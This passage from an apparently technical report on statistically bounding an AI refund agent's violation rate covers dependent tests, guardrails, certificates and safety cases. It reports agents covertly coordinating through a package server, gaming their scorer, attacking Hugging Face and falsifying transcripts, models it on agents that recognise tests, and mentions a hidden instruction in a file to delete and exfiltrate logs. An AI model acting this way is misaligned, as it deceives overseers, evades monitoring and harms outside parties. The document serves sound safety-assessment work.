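When λ = θ, the previous result makes no difference and the formula reduces to (1 − θ)ⁿ. For small θ, the general formula is close to e^(−(1−λ)nθ), so n dependent runs provide about as much evidence as (1 − λ)n independent ones. If λ were 0.9, the shop's 1,000 clean runs would provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. An agent with a violation rate of 2 in 1,000 would complete all 1,000 runs without a violation 82% of the time, compared with 14% if the runs were independent.

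At λ = 1, every test repeats the first result. A system that fails 1% of the time then has a 99% chance of passing any number of tests, and tests after the first provide no information.

An assessor rarely knows λ, so Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference. They ask the assessor only how likely the dependence is to be positive or negative. The worst prior assigns the positive dependence to systems that break the limit but pass all their tests together, because it does the most harm there.

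In one example, the limit is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, the target British assessors used for a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessor gives 5% probability to positive dependence between tests and 5% to negative dependence. As the system passes more tests without a failure, confidence in the claim at first rises almost as fast as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. An ordinary system with a small failure rate would eventually fail a test, so after a long enough run without failures, the most likely explanation is an unsafe system whose tests all succeed together. The possibility of negative dependence has no visible effect.

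The fall to zero depends on the prior, which in these examples is continuous over the failure rate and gives no probability to a system that never fails. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which some prior belief in a fault-free system brings the cautious figure much closer to the ordinary one. They also mention two reasons why an unreliable system might keep passing: the tests may be easier than real demands, or the checking program may miss failures. Passing another thousand tests makes neither less likely, but the shop can investigate both.

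A second paper by Salako and Zhao, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), extends the method to records that include failures. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, and that a record with no failures can justify less confidence in a system than a record with a few. This can happen because, in the formula, a success can never follow a failure if λ is 1, so a single isolated failure rules out the most dangerous kind of dependence. In general, though, each extra failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

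The shop can check whether its runs are independent by looking at a common event, such as a failed call. About 28% of runs should contain at least one. If runs are independent, a batch of 100 will usually have between 19 and 37 such runs. If one batch has 5 and another has 70, the runs share a cause, perhaps an outage, and the 1,000 runs provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would. An even spread of failed calls suggests that outages aren't a problem, but forbidden refunds could still have some other shared cause.

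### Agents that communicated

Dependence can also arise because the agents interact. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software packages through the same internal server, and some found that they could leave messages there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from another laboratory. Roughly 1,200 agents joined an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to trick the program that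 scored them. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

A Bayesian update that treats each run as independent could not describe these runs. If an assessor had estimated from properly isolated tests that 1 agent in 1,000 would attack an outside company, they would expect about one attacker among 1,200 independent runs, and even ten would be very unlikely. Once the agents could share plans, hundreds attacked together. Dependence between runs therefore changes the pattern of harm as well as the evidence. An average of 1 violation in 1,000 runs might mean ten scattered violations in 10,000 runs, or none for months and then several hundred in a day.

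The refund agent could have a small version of this problem if it can write notes on a customer's account. If it wrongly records "refund limit waived" in one run, agents in later runs may break the rules as a result. To justify treating runs as independent, the shop needs evidence about the design, such as a list of everything one run can write and another can read. In the OpenAI incident, the package server would have belonged on that list, even though nobody intended it for communication.

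METR also found that agents had tried to falsify their transcripts. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had solved the task. Some worked out how to make the transcript show a different command from the one that had run. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small in scale. These transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so the figure doesn't apply to agents in general. There was also too much material for people to read, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

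If the log is false, the counts are unreliable. When the shop's log records each violation with probability c, a log with no violations is evidence only about cθ, the rate of recorded violations. With c = 0.5, the 95% bound on θ doubles from 0.0047 to about 0.0095. If the agent can hide every forbidden refund, c is zero and the log supports no bound. The count of forbidden refunds should therefore come from the payment system, where the agent cannot alter the record.

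### Use that differs from testing

Even with independent runs and an honest log, the bound applies only to the operational profile of the test. Recovery took up 2% of the refund agent's steps. If recovery takes up 10% of steps in use, a 20-step run has 18 steps in W and 2 in R, and

θ ≈ 18 f_W + 2 f_R

With posterior means of 1/19,604 for f_W and 1/404 for f_R, the mean of θ rises from about 0.0020 to 0.0059. The agent itself is unchanged, but it spends more time in the state for which the shop has less evidence.

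| Share of steps in R | Mean of θ | 95% bound on θ | Probability that θ is below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in the test | 0.0020 | 0.0047 | 27% |
| 5% | 0.0034 | 0.0086 | 13% |
| 10% | 0.0059 | 0.016 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.011 | 0.030 | 4% |

A change of this kind shows up in the live logs long before any violation does. The shop would expect about 40 recovery steps in 100 live runs, but at the higher rate it would see about 200. It can also prepare by collecting more data on recovery. With the 2,600 clean recovery steps from staged failures, the bound at a 10% share falls from 0.016 to 0.0038.

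An assessor who had modelled only whole runs could not make this correction. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) makes the same criticism of safety claims for self-driving cars, which often rest on a single accident rate per mile. That rate treats a mile on an empty motorway like a mile in a snowy town. Popov instead gives each driving condition its own accident rate with a Beta prior, and puts a Dirichlet prior on the share of miles in each condition. The overall rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by these shares.

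Popov's main example has five driving conditions. The most dangerous has a mean accident rate of about 6.6 per 1,000 miles, and its expected share of driving under the prior is 10%. Five cars then cover 500 miles without an accident, with a quarter of those miles in the most dangerous condition. Popov compares the resulting confidence in two limits on the overall accident rate under the five-condition model, a single-rate model and conservative Bayesian inference. To make the comparison fair, he derives both the single-rate prior and the starting confidence for conservative Bayesian inference from the five-condition prior.

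| | At most 2 per 1,000 miles | At most 3 per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 41% | 82% |
| After, with a single accident rate | 56% | 91% |
| After, with conservative Bayesian inference | 54% | 93% |
| After, with five conditions | 36% | 76% |

In the model with five driving conditions, 500 miles without an accident raised the estimated overall accident rate. The estimated rate fell in every condition, but the expected share of driving in the most dangerous condition rose from 10% to 23%, which more than offset the improvement. Conservative Bayesian inference does not detect this problem because it makes conservative assumptions only about the prior on the overall rate.

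Popov updates the shares with the test miles, which treats the roads a company chose for testing as evidence of where customers will drive. This is questionable because a company may deliberately test on difficult roads. The example depends on this step. If the shares stay at their prior means, the same 500 miles lower the average accident rate from 2.3 to 2.0 per 1,000 miles, whereas his update raises it to 2.5.

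Popov's broader criticism still holds despite this objection. A single-rate model gives the same answer for 500 easy miles as for 500 hard ones. He shows that it is equivalent to a model that separates the conditions but counts every mile as evidence about all of them. For the refund agent, a single-rate model would count 19,600 clean steps of ordinary work as clean steps of recovery too.

Like the refund agent's rows, his model makes the strong assumption that each condition can be updated separately, although one fault may cause accidents in several conditions. It also assumes that the accident rate within each condition is the same in testing and in use.

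### Agents that recognise a test

The last of these assumptions fails if the agent can tell a test from real work and behaves differently. Test customers may have invented names, or their orders may never ship. An agent that noticed such clues might follow the refund rules strictly during tests and less strictly afterwards. The ExploitGym agents planned their actions around what they thought the scorer would examine, though they did not change their behaviour exactly as in this example.

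To calculate the effect on the shop's claim, we start with the two-point prior from the engineers' stated belief, with a 90% chance that the violation rate is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. We then reserve 1% of the prior probability for an agent that never commits a violation in a test but exceeds the limit in use. Such an agent produces a clean test record with probability 1.

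| Clean test runs | Confidence in the claim, no chance of recognition | Confidence with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 50,000 | more than 99.9% | 38% |

At 1,000 runs the difference is only about one percentage point, but that brings the shop's confidence below 95%. After about 4,500 runs, further clean tests reduce confidence, for the same reason as in the work on dependent tests. An agent with a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably commit a violation in 50,000 runs, whereas an agent that recognises tests would not.

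The result is much worse under a uniform prior on θ. That prior gives 1,000 clean runs a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, because it puts most of its probability on high violation rates. The probability of an explanation under which a clean record is certain therefore rises from 1% to 91%. The default prior, which seemed cautious about ordinary violations, makes almost any suspicious explanation of a clean record look convincing. An assessor who wants to include such explanations first needs a believable prior for the ordinary agent.

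The test log can't show whether the agent recognises tests, since an agent that does and one that doesn't would leave the same record. The shop needs to compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. It could replay real requests in a copy of the live system that the agent can't distinguish from the original, or check whether ordinary outputs, such as look-ups, are equally frequent in tests and in use. A difference would be a warning, but matching frequencies would not prove that the agent treats improper refunds the same way in both.

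### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

An agent's behaviour in new conditions can be unpredictable even if the agent does not recognise when it is being tested. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that chooses the action its internal model of the world predicts will turn out best. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where people have observed the agent. These assumptions are generous because they rule out confusion and careless mistakes.

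In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the result also depends on the patient's blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how patients respond, but it must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit the original observations perfectly but disagree about these new patients. Working through the paper's equations gives the following chances of a good result.

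| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give B to the new patients, and an AI with the second would give A. An observer cannot work out which model the AI has from any amount of data on the original patients, because both models predict those data equally well. The difficulty arises because patients whose blood pressure happens to be at that level may differ in other ways from patients brought to that level by a drug.

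Some prediction is still possible. For two treatments, Bellot and colleagues give a lower limit on how strongly the AI prefers B to A in the new condition:

P(condition and good result under B) + P(condition and bad result under A) − 1

Both probabilities come from the original data. In the example, the limit is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Because it is negative, an observer can't rule out that the AI prefers A. If the condition had held for every original patient, the limit would equal the observed difference in success between B and A, and the choice would be predictable. If the condition had never occurred, the limit would be −1, which rules nothing out.

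This gives the shop a reason to test the conditions it worries about instead of inferring the agent's behaviour from similar ones. Failed calls in the test may have happened mostly on complicated orders. An outage would cause failed calls on simple orders too, and the agent might respond to those differently. The calculation with R at 10% of steps assumes that f_R stays the same when the cause of the failures changes. The engineers could test that assumption directly by staging failures on both simple and complicated orders, as an outage would cause.

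### A bound that requires the truth to be in the model

Since any single model may be wrong, an assessor could consider many models and use the most pessimistic one that remains plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They intend it for a guardrail, a program that checks each action before an AI takes it and blocks any whose probability of harm may be too high.

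Their method starts with a list of theories, which may be infinite as long as one can number its members. Each theory gives a probability to every possible sequence of observations and to harm from each action. Every theory has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as observations arrive. The observations need not be independent, so a theory may include memory, changing conditions or communication between runs. The argument then goes like this:

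1. Suppose one theory on the list is true. If its prior probability is P, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior probability never falls below δP, however long the observations continue.
2. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those ranked above it.
3. If α is smaller than δP, the true theory is among those kept at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ.
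4. The highest probability of harm that any of these theories gives is therefore at least as high as the true one.

The first step holds because the true theory generated the data. The data can lower that theory's posterior probability by chance, but the reciprocal of this probability does not rise on average, so it seldom grows to many times its starting value.

The guarantee requires a cautious guardrail. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1% and the assessor wanted 95% assurance, α would have to be below 0.0005, so the guardrail would have to take into account theories with posterior probabilities of about 1 in 2,000. In the shop's case, the theory that the agent recognises tests still has a probability of about 1.2% after 1,000 clean runs, so the guardrail would include it. The bound on harm would then be the violation rate that theory predicts for real use.

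Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion. The agent begins with 1,024 equally likely theories of how rewards work, one of which is true. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all the theories. The guarantee held in this game, but the agent earned little reward at the settings that made the guarantee strong.

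The theorem also depends on its first supposition. If the true theory is missing from the list, its prior probability is zero, so no positive α is small enough and the guarantee fails. This can easily happen. The refund agent's priors cover every possible set of rows for a controller with states W and R, but they give no probability to an agent that becomes dangerous only after repeated failures, copies a false note from another run or recognises a test. Even if the true theory is a controller with those two states, the priors don't meet the condition, because a continuous Dirichlet distribution gives zero probability to any single set of rows.

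According to Bengio and colleagues, if observations are independent and the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the candidates that best predict the observations. Those candidates can still underestimate the risk of rare harm. For the agent that is dangerous only after repeated failures, the two-state model would converge to the average risk over all recovery steps. That average would be right for the tested conditions but, as the earlier calculation showed, far too low during an outage.

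The main objection to the bound is that checking its condition, that the list contains the true theory, may be as hard as proving the system safe. An assessor would have to know that one of the listed theories correctly describes the agent and its surroundings, including every way harm can arise. A longer list makes the condition easier to believe, but it leaves less prior probability for each theory, so α has to be smaller and the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues treat the condition as a limitation to remove, and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, much as people imagine particular ways a plan could go wrong.

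Ordinary data can't separate two theories about the harm variable. In one, the variable means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that the system has recorded harm. While the recording works, both theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory about records. An agent that falsifies its transcript exploits this difference. A guardrail that has kept both theories could still block the first attempt at tampering, if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

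## Checking the result against bounds that need no prior

The guardrail's guarantee fails if the prior excludes the true hypothesis, and nearly every other bound so far also depends on a prior. The shop can calculate a confidence bound, which needs no prior, from its 1,000 clean runs in one line and compare it with the controller's figure of 0.0047.

### The confidence bound for a clean record

If an agent's violation rate is q, the chance of N independent clean runs is (1 − q)^N. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the assessor rejects every rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest rate left satisfies

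(1 − q)^N = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) starts from this equation in its analysis of nuclear protection systems. Since ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, q is close to 3/N, an approximation known as the rule of three. For the shop, q is 0.0030, and supporting the claim of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean runs.

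The Clopper–Pearson bound, also called the exact binomial bound, extends this to records with violations. After v violations in N runs, the bound is the value that a Beta(v + 1, N − v) variable stays below with 95% probability. One violation in 1,000 runs raises the bound to 0.0047. Some software instead reports a two-sided interval with 2.5% at each end, which has an upper end of 0.0037 after 1,000 clean runs, so a reviewer should check which version a safety case uses.

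The 95% is a property of the procedure, not the probability that this agent's true value lies in the interval. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value. It calls a method sound only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every possible true value, and it recommends Clopper–Pearson partly because that method meets this standard.

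Suppose the agent's true violation rate θ is 0.004. It will complete 1,000 clean runs 1.8% of the time, and the shop will then report a bound of 0.0030, which is too low. Any record with a violation gives a bound of at least 0.0047, so the procedure is right 98.2% of the time, even though it is wrong after every clean record from this agent. So we can't read the 95% as the probability that θ is below 0.0030 given the clean record. Only a credible bound, which requires a prior, can be read that way.

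A 95% credible bound has 95% coverage only on average over the prior. For the two-state controller, Perks's prior gives an upper bound of 0.0019 after a clean record. An agent with a true rate of 0.002 has a 13.5% chance of a clean record, and the bound would then be too low. Coverage for that agent is therefore at most 86.5%.

| Method, after 1,000 clean runs | 95% bound on θ |
|---|---|
| Confidence bound from whole runs | 0.0030 |
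| Credible bound, uniform prior on θ | 0.0030 |
| Controller with two states, uniform prior | 0.0047 |
| Controller with two states, Jeffreys's prior | 0.0030 |
| Controller with two states, Perks's prior | 0.0019 |

The controller's bound of 0.0047 equals the confidence bound for one violation in 1,000 runs. The log contains no violations, but with a uniform prior on each row, the second state raises the bound as much as a real violation would. Perks's prior lowers the bound instead, and a shop that reports 0.0019 needs evidence from outside the log to justify a figure below 0.0030, the confidence bound for no violations. The conservative calculation supported a limit of 0.001, a third of that confidence bound, only because it started from the engineers' 90% belief.

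A bound that needs no prior still depends on assumptions about the runs. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) lists the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to this calculation. The tests must be independent and follow the distribution of demands in use, the testers must be able to detect every failure, and there must be more than 100 tests and no failures. Britain's nuclear regulator recommends 99% confidence. At that level, supporting a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 tests without a failure, and the protection system at Sizewell B went through 5,000 tests. The shop's bound at 99% confidence is 0.0046.

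### Deciding when to stop

A confidence bound also depends on the plan for the test. Suppose the shop recalculates its bound after every run, keeps going after a violation, and stops as soon as the bound reaches 0.001. This can happen after 2,995 clean runs, or after about 4,740 runs with one violation, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. An agent whose true violation rate is exactly 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points, but about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four.

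In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) find this mistake in most earlier work on learning a model's transition probabilities from samples. They compare it to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with the stated confidence, so the tester can stop at any time. With these sequences and a more efficient algorithm, their program needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best program.

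*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to limit how often a language model gives a false answer. It builds on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any violation rate but takes no advantage of rates near zero. Even for a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's upper bound for a clean record is

√(ln(1/0.05) / (2N))

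or 0.039 for the shop, 13 times the Clopper–Pearson bound. Reaching 0.001 would take about 1.5 million clean runs. For a claim about rare violations, the shop does better to fix the number of runs beforehand and use Clopper–Pearson.

### When a state-by-state model earns its assumptions

Whole-run counting requires no list of states and no Markov assumption. It is the safer choice when the claim is about the same kind of run that was tested, especially if the engineers doubt their choice of states.

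The count is much less useful for claims about something the shop didn't test. The shop could treat a 1,000-step run as 50 separate 20-step runs and report 1 − 0.997^50, or 14%, but this assumes that the agent is as safe at step 1,000 as in its first 20 steps. The controller allows the risk to change as the agent moves between W and R, but it can't represent a risk that grows with the length of the conversation unless the engineers add states for it. A state-by-state model can also give a warning during a run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks which data an agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible, and uses that state to calculate the probability of an eventual violation.

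A changed mix of conditions is the clearest reason to count by state, and it doesn't require a prior. Bishop and Povyakalo derive a bound for tests divided into classes of demand, then extend it to segments of a program that may run several times per execution. The same reasoning applies to the refund agent's states. Let nᵢ be the number of clean test steps in state i, and xᵢ the average number of steps that a run in use spends there. The clean record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any forbidden-output rates fᵢ for which Σ nᵢfᵢ is at most 2.996. The risk per run is at most Σ xᵢfᵢ. The worst case puts all the risk into the state with the fewest test steps relative to its use, so

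θ ≤ 2.996 × max(xᵢ / nᵢ)

In the test mix, the ratio is 19.6/19,600 for W and 0.4/400 for R. Both equal 1/1,000, so the bound is 0.0030 again. Splitting the states more finely would not change this bound, whereas it raised the credible bound under a fixed prior parameter.

| Share of steps in R | Bound without a prior | Credible bound, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as in the test | 0.0030 | 0.0047 |
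| 5% | 0.0075 | 0.0086 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The two columns converge because R, the state with the least data, increasingly dominates both. The formula assumes the new mix is known, so the shop should use the highest share of recovery it considers possible.

The bound can rise sharply if conditions that were rare in testing are more common in use. In Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example, a system passes 3,000 tests, only six of which belong to the rarest class, and the 95% bound on its failure probability is 0.001. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the exact bound rises to 0.040. Another 300 tests of that class, a tenth of the original number, would have kept the bound to 0.0022.

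### Replacing a component

Suppose the payment system has a check that should block improper refunds. A customer receives an improper refund only if the agent attempts it and the check lets it through. The shop tests the check separately by submitting improper refunds for 2,000 new requests from the usual mix, and the check blocks them all.

Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the agent and the check fail independently. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) take the worst case, in which both fail on exactly the same requests. If q is the share of such requests, each of the 1,000 agent runs and each of the 2,000 tests of the check had a chance q of exposing the problem. All 3,000 therefore count toward the bound, which is just under 0.001. The tests of the check count only if the improper refunds in them resemble the ones the agent would attempt.

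If the shop then replaces the language model, it loses the 1,000 agent runs but keeps the 2,000 tests of the check, and the bound becomes 0.0015. When a failure of either component alone causes harm, the result is weaker, and only the component with the fewest tests determines the bound.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents with several layers of protection. When the model changes, the developer can keep the structure of the safety argument but has to estimate the probabilities again from new runs. According to the paper, combining intervals from each layer also makes the final bound wider with every added layer.

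### ProbGuard's sampling guarantee

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only ProbGuard treated safety as a probability. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of staying safe predicted by its learned Markov chain has an error of at most ε.

The proof has two steps. First, enough visits to each state make every estimated transition probability accurate. Second, a conditioning number B limits how much small errors in the transitions can grow when the model checker combines them over many steps. With K states, the required number of visits to each is

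(1.1 × B)² × (2/ε²) × ln(2K/δ) × c

where c is at most 1/4 and is smaller when the next state is nearly certain. For the household agent, Wang and colleagues measured values of B from 1 to 481, which explains why the number of runs required for an error of 0.1 ranged from 530 to 100,000. For self-driving cars, B was between 10 million and 100 million. Raw frequencies brought the requirement for cars down to between 185 and 1,016 runs, but the guarantee then covers only the one property that the monitor checks.

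An error of 0.1 is far too large for the shop, because a learned chain could predict no violations when the true rate was 10%. Cutting the error to 0.001 multiplies the visits required by about 100 in states where the next move is nearly certain, and by about 10,000 where it is close to 50/50. ProbGuard checks its stopping condition after every new run, so the objection to repeated checking seems to apply to it too.

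The monitor was useful even with too few runs for the guarantee to apply. Warning the household agent reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 14.1%, while completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks.

### Certificates for any controller

Baheri and Wei certify a filter between the agent and its tools rather than the agent itself. Their certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm. The bound holds for any controller used with the filter, including a hostile one, so a developer can replace the language model without recalculating it.

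For each combination of state and tool call, they start with the logged frequencies of what happened next. They then consider every distribution whose total absolute difference from those frequencies is at most

β = √((2/n) × ln((2^k − 2) × R/δ))

where n is the number of observations, fixed in advance, k is the number of possible outcomes and R is the number of rows. This set of distributions is an L1 ball. The certificate is the highest probability of harm over all permitted tool calls and all distributions in the balls, worked out backwards from the end of the run as in an interval Markov model.

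The certificate depends on four assumptions besides a complete list of outcomes:

- The predicates and the tool call contain everything relevant to what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so the model never leaves an unsafe state.
- The agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person.
- The environment responds in the same way to every controller.

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid where they knew the true probabilities. From 12,000 logged episodes, they built a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%, while the exact worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated this with 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. With more data, the certified risk for the first filter fell from 18.9% at 3,000 episodes to 2.3% at 120,000.

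In the file system, Baheri and Wei put three small language models and a scripted agent behind a filter built only from the scripted agent's logs. Varying the models' settings gave seven controllers, which ran 150 episodes each. In about 30% of episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With the filter, no controller caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. From these results, the zero-failure bound puts each controller's rate of harm below 2% and the average across the seven below 0.29%, but the lower figure doesn't apply to any single controller.

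The L1 ball works poorly for the shop's own claim because its radius shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of observations, as in Hoeffding's inequality. If the engineers had fixed the two sample sizes in advance and put such balls around the refund agent's output rows, the probability of the forbidden refund could be as high as 1.1% per step in W and 7.4% in R, and the bound on θ would be above 20%. The method works much better when the filter can block every call that might lead to harm, because the certified risk then falls to zero.

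The bound is also sensitive to memory. If the true probabilities in a row vary with earlier history by up to η, measured as a total absolute difference, the bound rises by up to Tη/2 over T steps. For a 20-step run, an η of 0.0001 would use up the shop's allowance of 0.001. The logs are far too small to rule out an effect of this size.

### Component failures without independence

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate the risk of a particular sequence of tool calls. Their monitor intercepts each proposed call, calculates the highest probability that it would break a policy, and blocks the call if that probability exceeds a limit. The inputs are failure rates of components, such as a program that removes personal data. An engineer tests each component on labelled examples and takes the Clopper–Pearson upper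 bound on its failure rate.

In their example, an agent removes the sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

Without independence, the removal could fail only when file A is sensitive, which has probability 0.1. The two sources of leaks might also never coincide, in which case their probabilities add up to 0.3. A monitor with a limit of 0.3 would block the transfer under this calculation but allow it under the one that assumes independence. The difference can be much larger when the removal program runs twice, because a program that misses an item once will probably miss it again, while assuming independence cuts the calculated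 failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01.

Finding the exact worst case takes exponential time, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that never falls below it. On 197 command-line tasks with a risk limit of 0.2, their monitor blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. Sampling that assumed the components fail independently caught only 60% of those actions. The researchers generated the components' failure rates at random and judged every method against the exact worst case, so the experiment measures the accuracy of the calculation, not how many real leaks the monitor would prevent.

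Assuming independence can also be too strict. When the researchers specified that all input files were positively correlated, about 39% of the actions blocked under independence were within the limit.

The guarantee assumes that attackers can't affect the failure rates, and it weakens over long runs. If a component has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use and any failure causes harm, the worst-case risk over 20 uses is 2%. Over 1,000 uses it is 100%, because two failures might never occur in the same run. If failures were independent, the worst-case risk over 1,000 uses would be 63%.

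| Method | Data and result | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-run count | 1,000 clean runs give 0.0030 | This agent, in runs like the test |
| Count by state, no prior | The same runs give 0.015 with 10% recovery | This agent, in a new but known mix of states |
| ProbGuard | 530 to 100,000 runs for an error of 0.1 | Predictions from the learned chain |
| Runtime certificate | 12,000 episodes give 0.072; the true worst case is 0.009 | Any controller behind the filter |
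| Component failure rates | 0.30 in the file example | One proposed sequence of tool calls |

### The case for each school

The main argument for confidence bounds is that a developer can't improve the result by choosing a favourable prior. Budde and colleagues require coverage for every true value because a method that is right on average can still be wrong too often for the system under test. A reviewer can also check the shop's 0.0030 with a calculator.

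A Bayesian would reply that the shop has one agent and one record, and wants to know how likely this agent is to meet the limit. A confidence bound can't give that probability. It also leaves out the engineers' review of the payment system and the 4,000 clean runs of an earlier version. Defenders of confidence bounds can accept this and still object that counting such evidence depends on someone's judgement, for example in choosing the weight w for old runs.

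The Bayesian approach has two advantages over the simple confidence bound. The posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, and the prior can include doubt about independence, as Salako and Zhao's does, whereas the bound assumes independence. But in both cases the Bayesian result is only as reliable as the prior.

Experiments are inconclusive. In the file-system experiment, Baheri and Wei's Dirichlet filter was as safe as their certified one but blocked about twice as many combinations of state and tool call.

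At 1,000 clean runs, both calculations put the shop over the limit, at 0.0030 and 0.0047. At 4,000 clean runs, the confidence bound would be under the limit at 0.00075, but the two-state controller with a uniform prior would still be over it at 0.0012. If the claim covers only 20-step runs under the tested conditions, the shop can rely on the confidence bound from whole runs, since the controller's higher figure comes from giving each state its own prior. If the claim must also hold during an outage, that bound isn't enough. With recovery at 10% of steps, a bound calculated separately for each state would be about 0.0037 even without a prior, so the shop would need more recovery data to make the claim.

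## Putting the figure into the safety case and keeping it current

Suppose the shop keeps testing the same agent, with the same mix of ordinary work and recovery, until it has 4,750 clean runs. The two-state controller with a uniform prior then gives a 95% credible bound just under 0.001, so the shop can write that it is 95% sure that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 is a violation. That claim still depends on parts of the safety case that testing more refunds cannot establish.

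### Where the bound sits

The top-level claim in the shop's safety case is that the agent is safe enough to handle refunds. It rests on two sub-claims: that the forbidden refund covers the harms the shop cares about, and that violations are rare enough. The bound supports only the second sub-claim, and only if four further claims hold.

| Supporting claim | Evidence the shop could offer | Effect on the bound if the claim is false |
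|---|---|---|
| The states W and R capture the history that matters | Memory tests, staged runs with repeated failures | It may be several times too low during an outage |
| The log records every forbidden refund | Payment records, improper refunds planted as a check | It doubles to 0.002 if the log catches only half |
| Test conditions match use | Comparison of test and live logs | It rises to 0.0034 if recovery takes up 10% of steps |
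| The prior is justified | A dated list of the evidence behind it | An overoptimistic prior can pass an agent with hardly any tests |

The shop can measure some of this directly. If its engineers plant 300 improper refunds in the records and the checking program flags them all, the 95% lower confidence limit on the program's detection rate is 99%, provided the planted refunds resemble real ones.

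In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this kind of condition a sideclaim and say that such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. They also distinguish a probability that forms part of a claim, such as a failure rate, from the assessor's confidence that the argument for the claim is right. Assessing that confidence is not redundant for the shop, because its 95% comes from a calculation that assumes all four supporting claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, say the assessment seems redundant when the claim already states a confidence level, as the shop's does.

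### How doubt about the supporting claims limits confidence

Suppose the shop's engineers are 90% sure that all four claims hold. The overall probability that the agent meets its limit is then

P(θ < 0.001) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × q

where q is the probability that the agent meets the limit even though at least one supporting claim is false. If the shop knows nothing about q, it can count only on the first term, which is 0.855. If q were 1, the total would be 0.955.

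More testing can't close this gap. Even if testing raised the 0.95 to 1, the total would be 0.9 + 0.1q, which reaches 95% only if q is at least one half. The next table shows how many clean runs the two-state controller needs for 95% overall confidence when q is zero.

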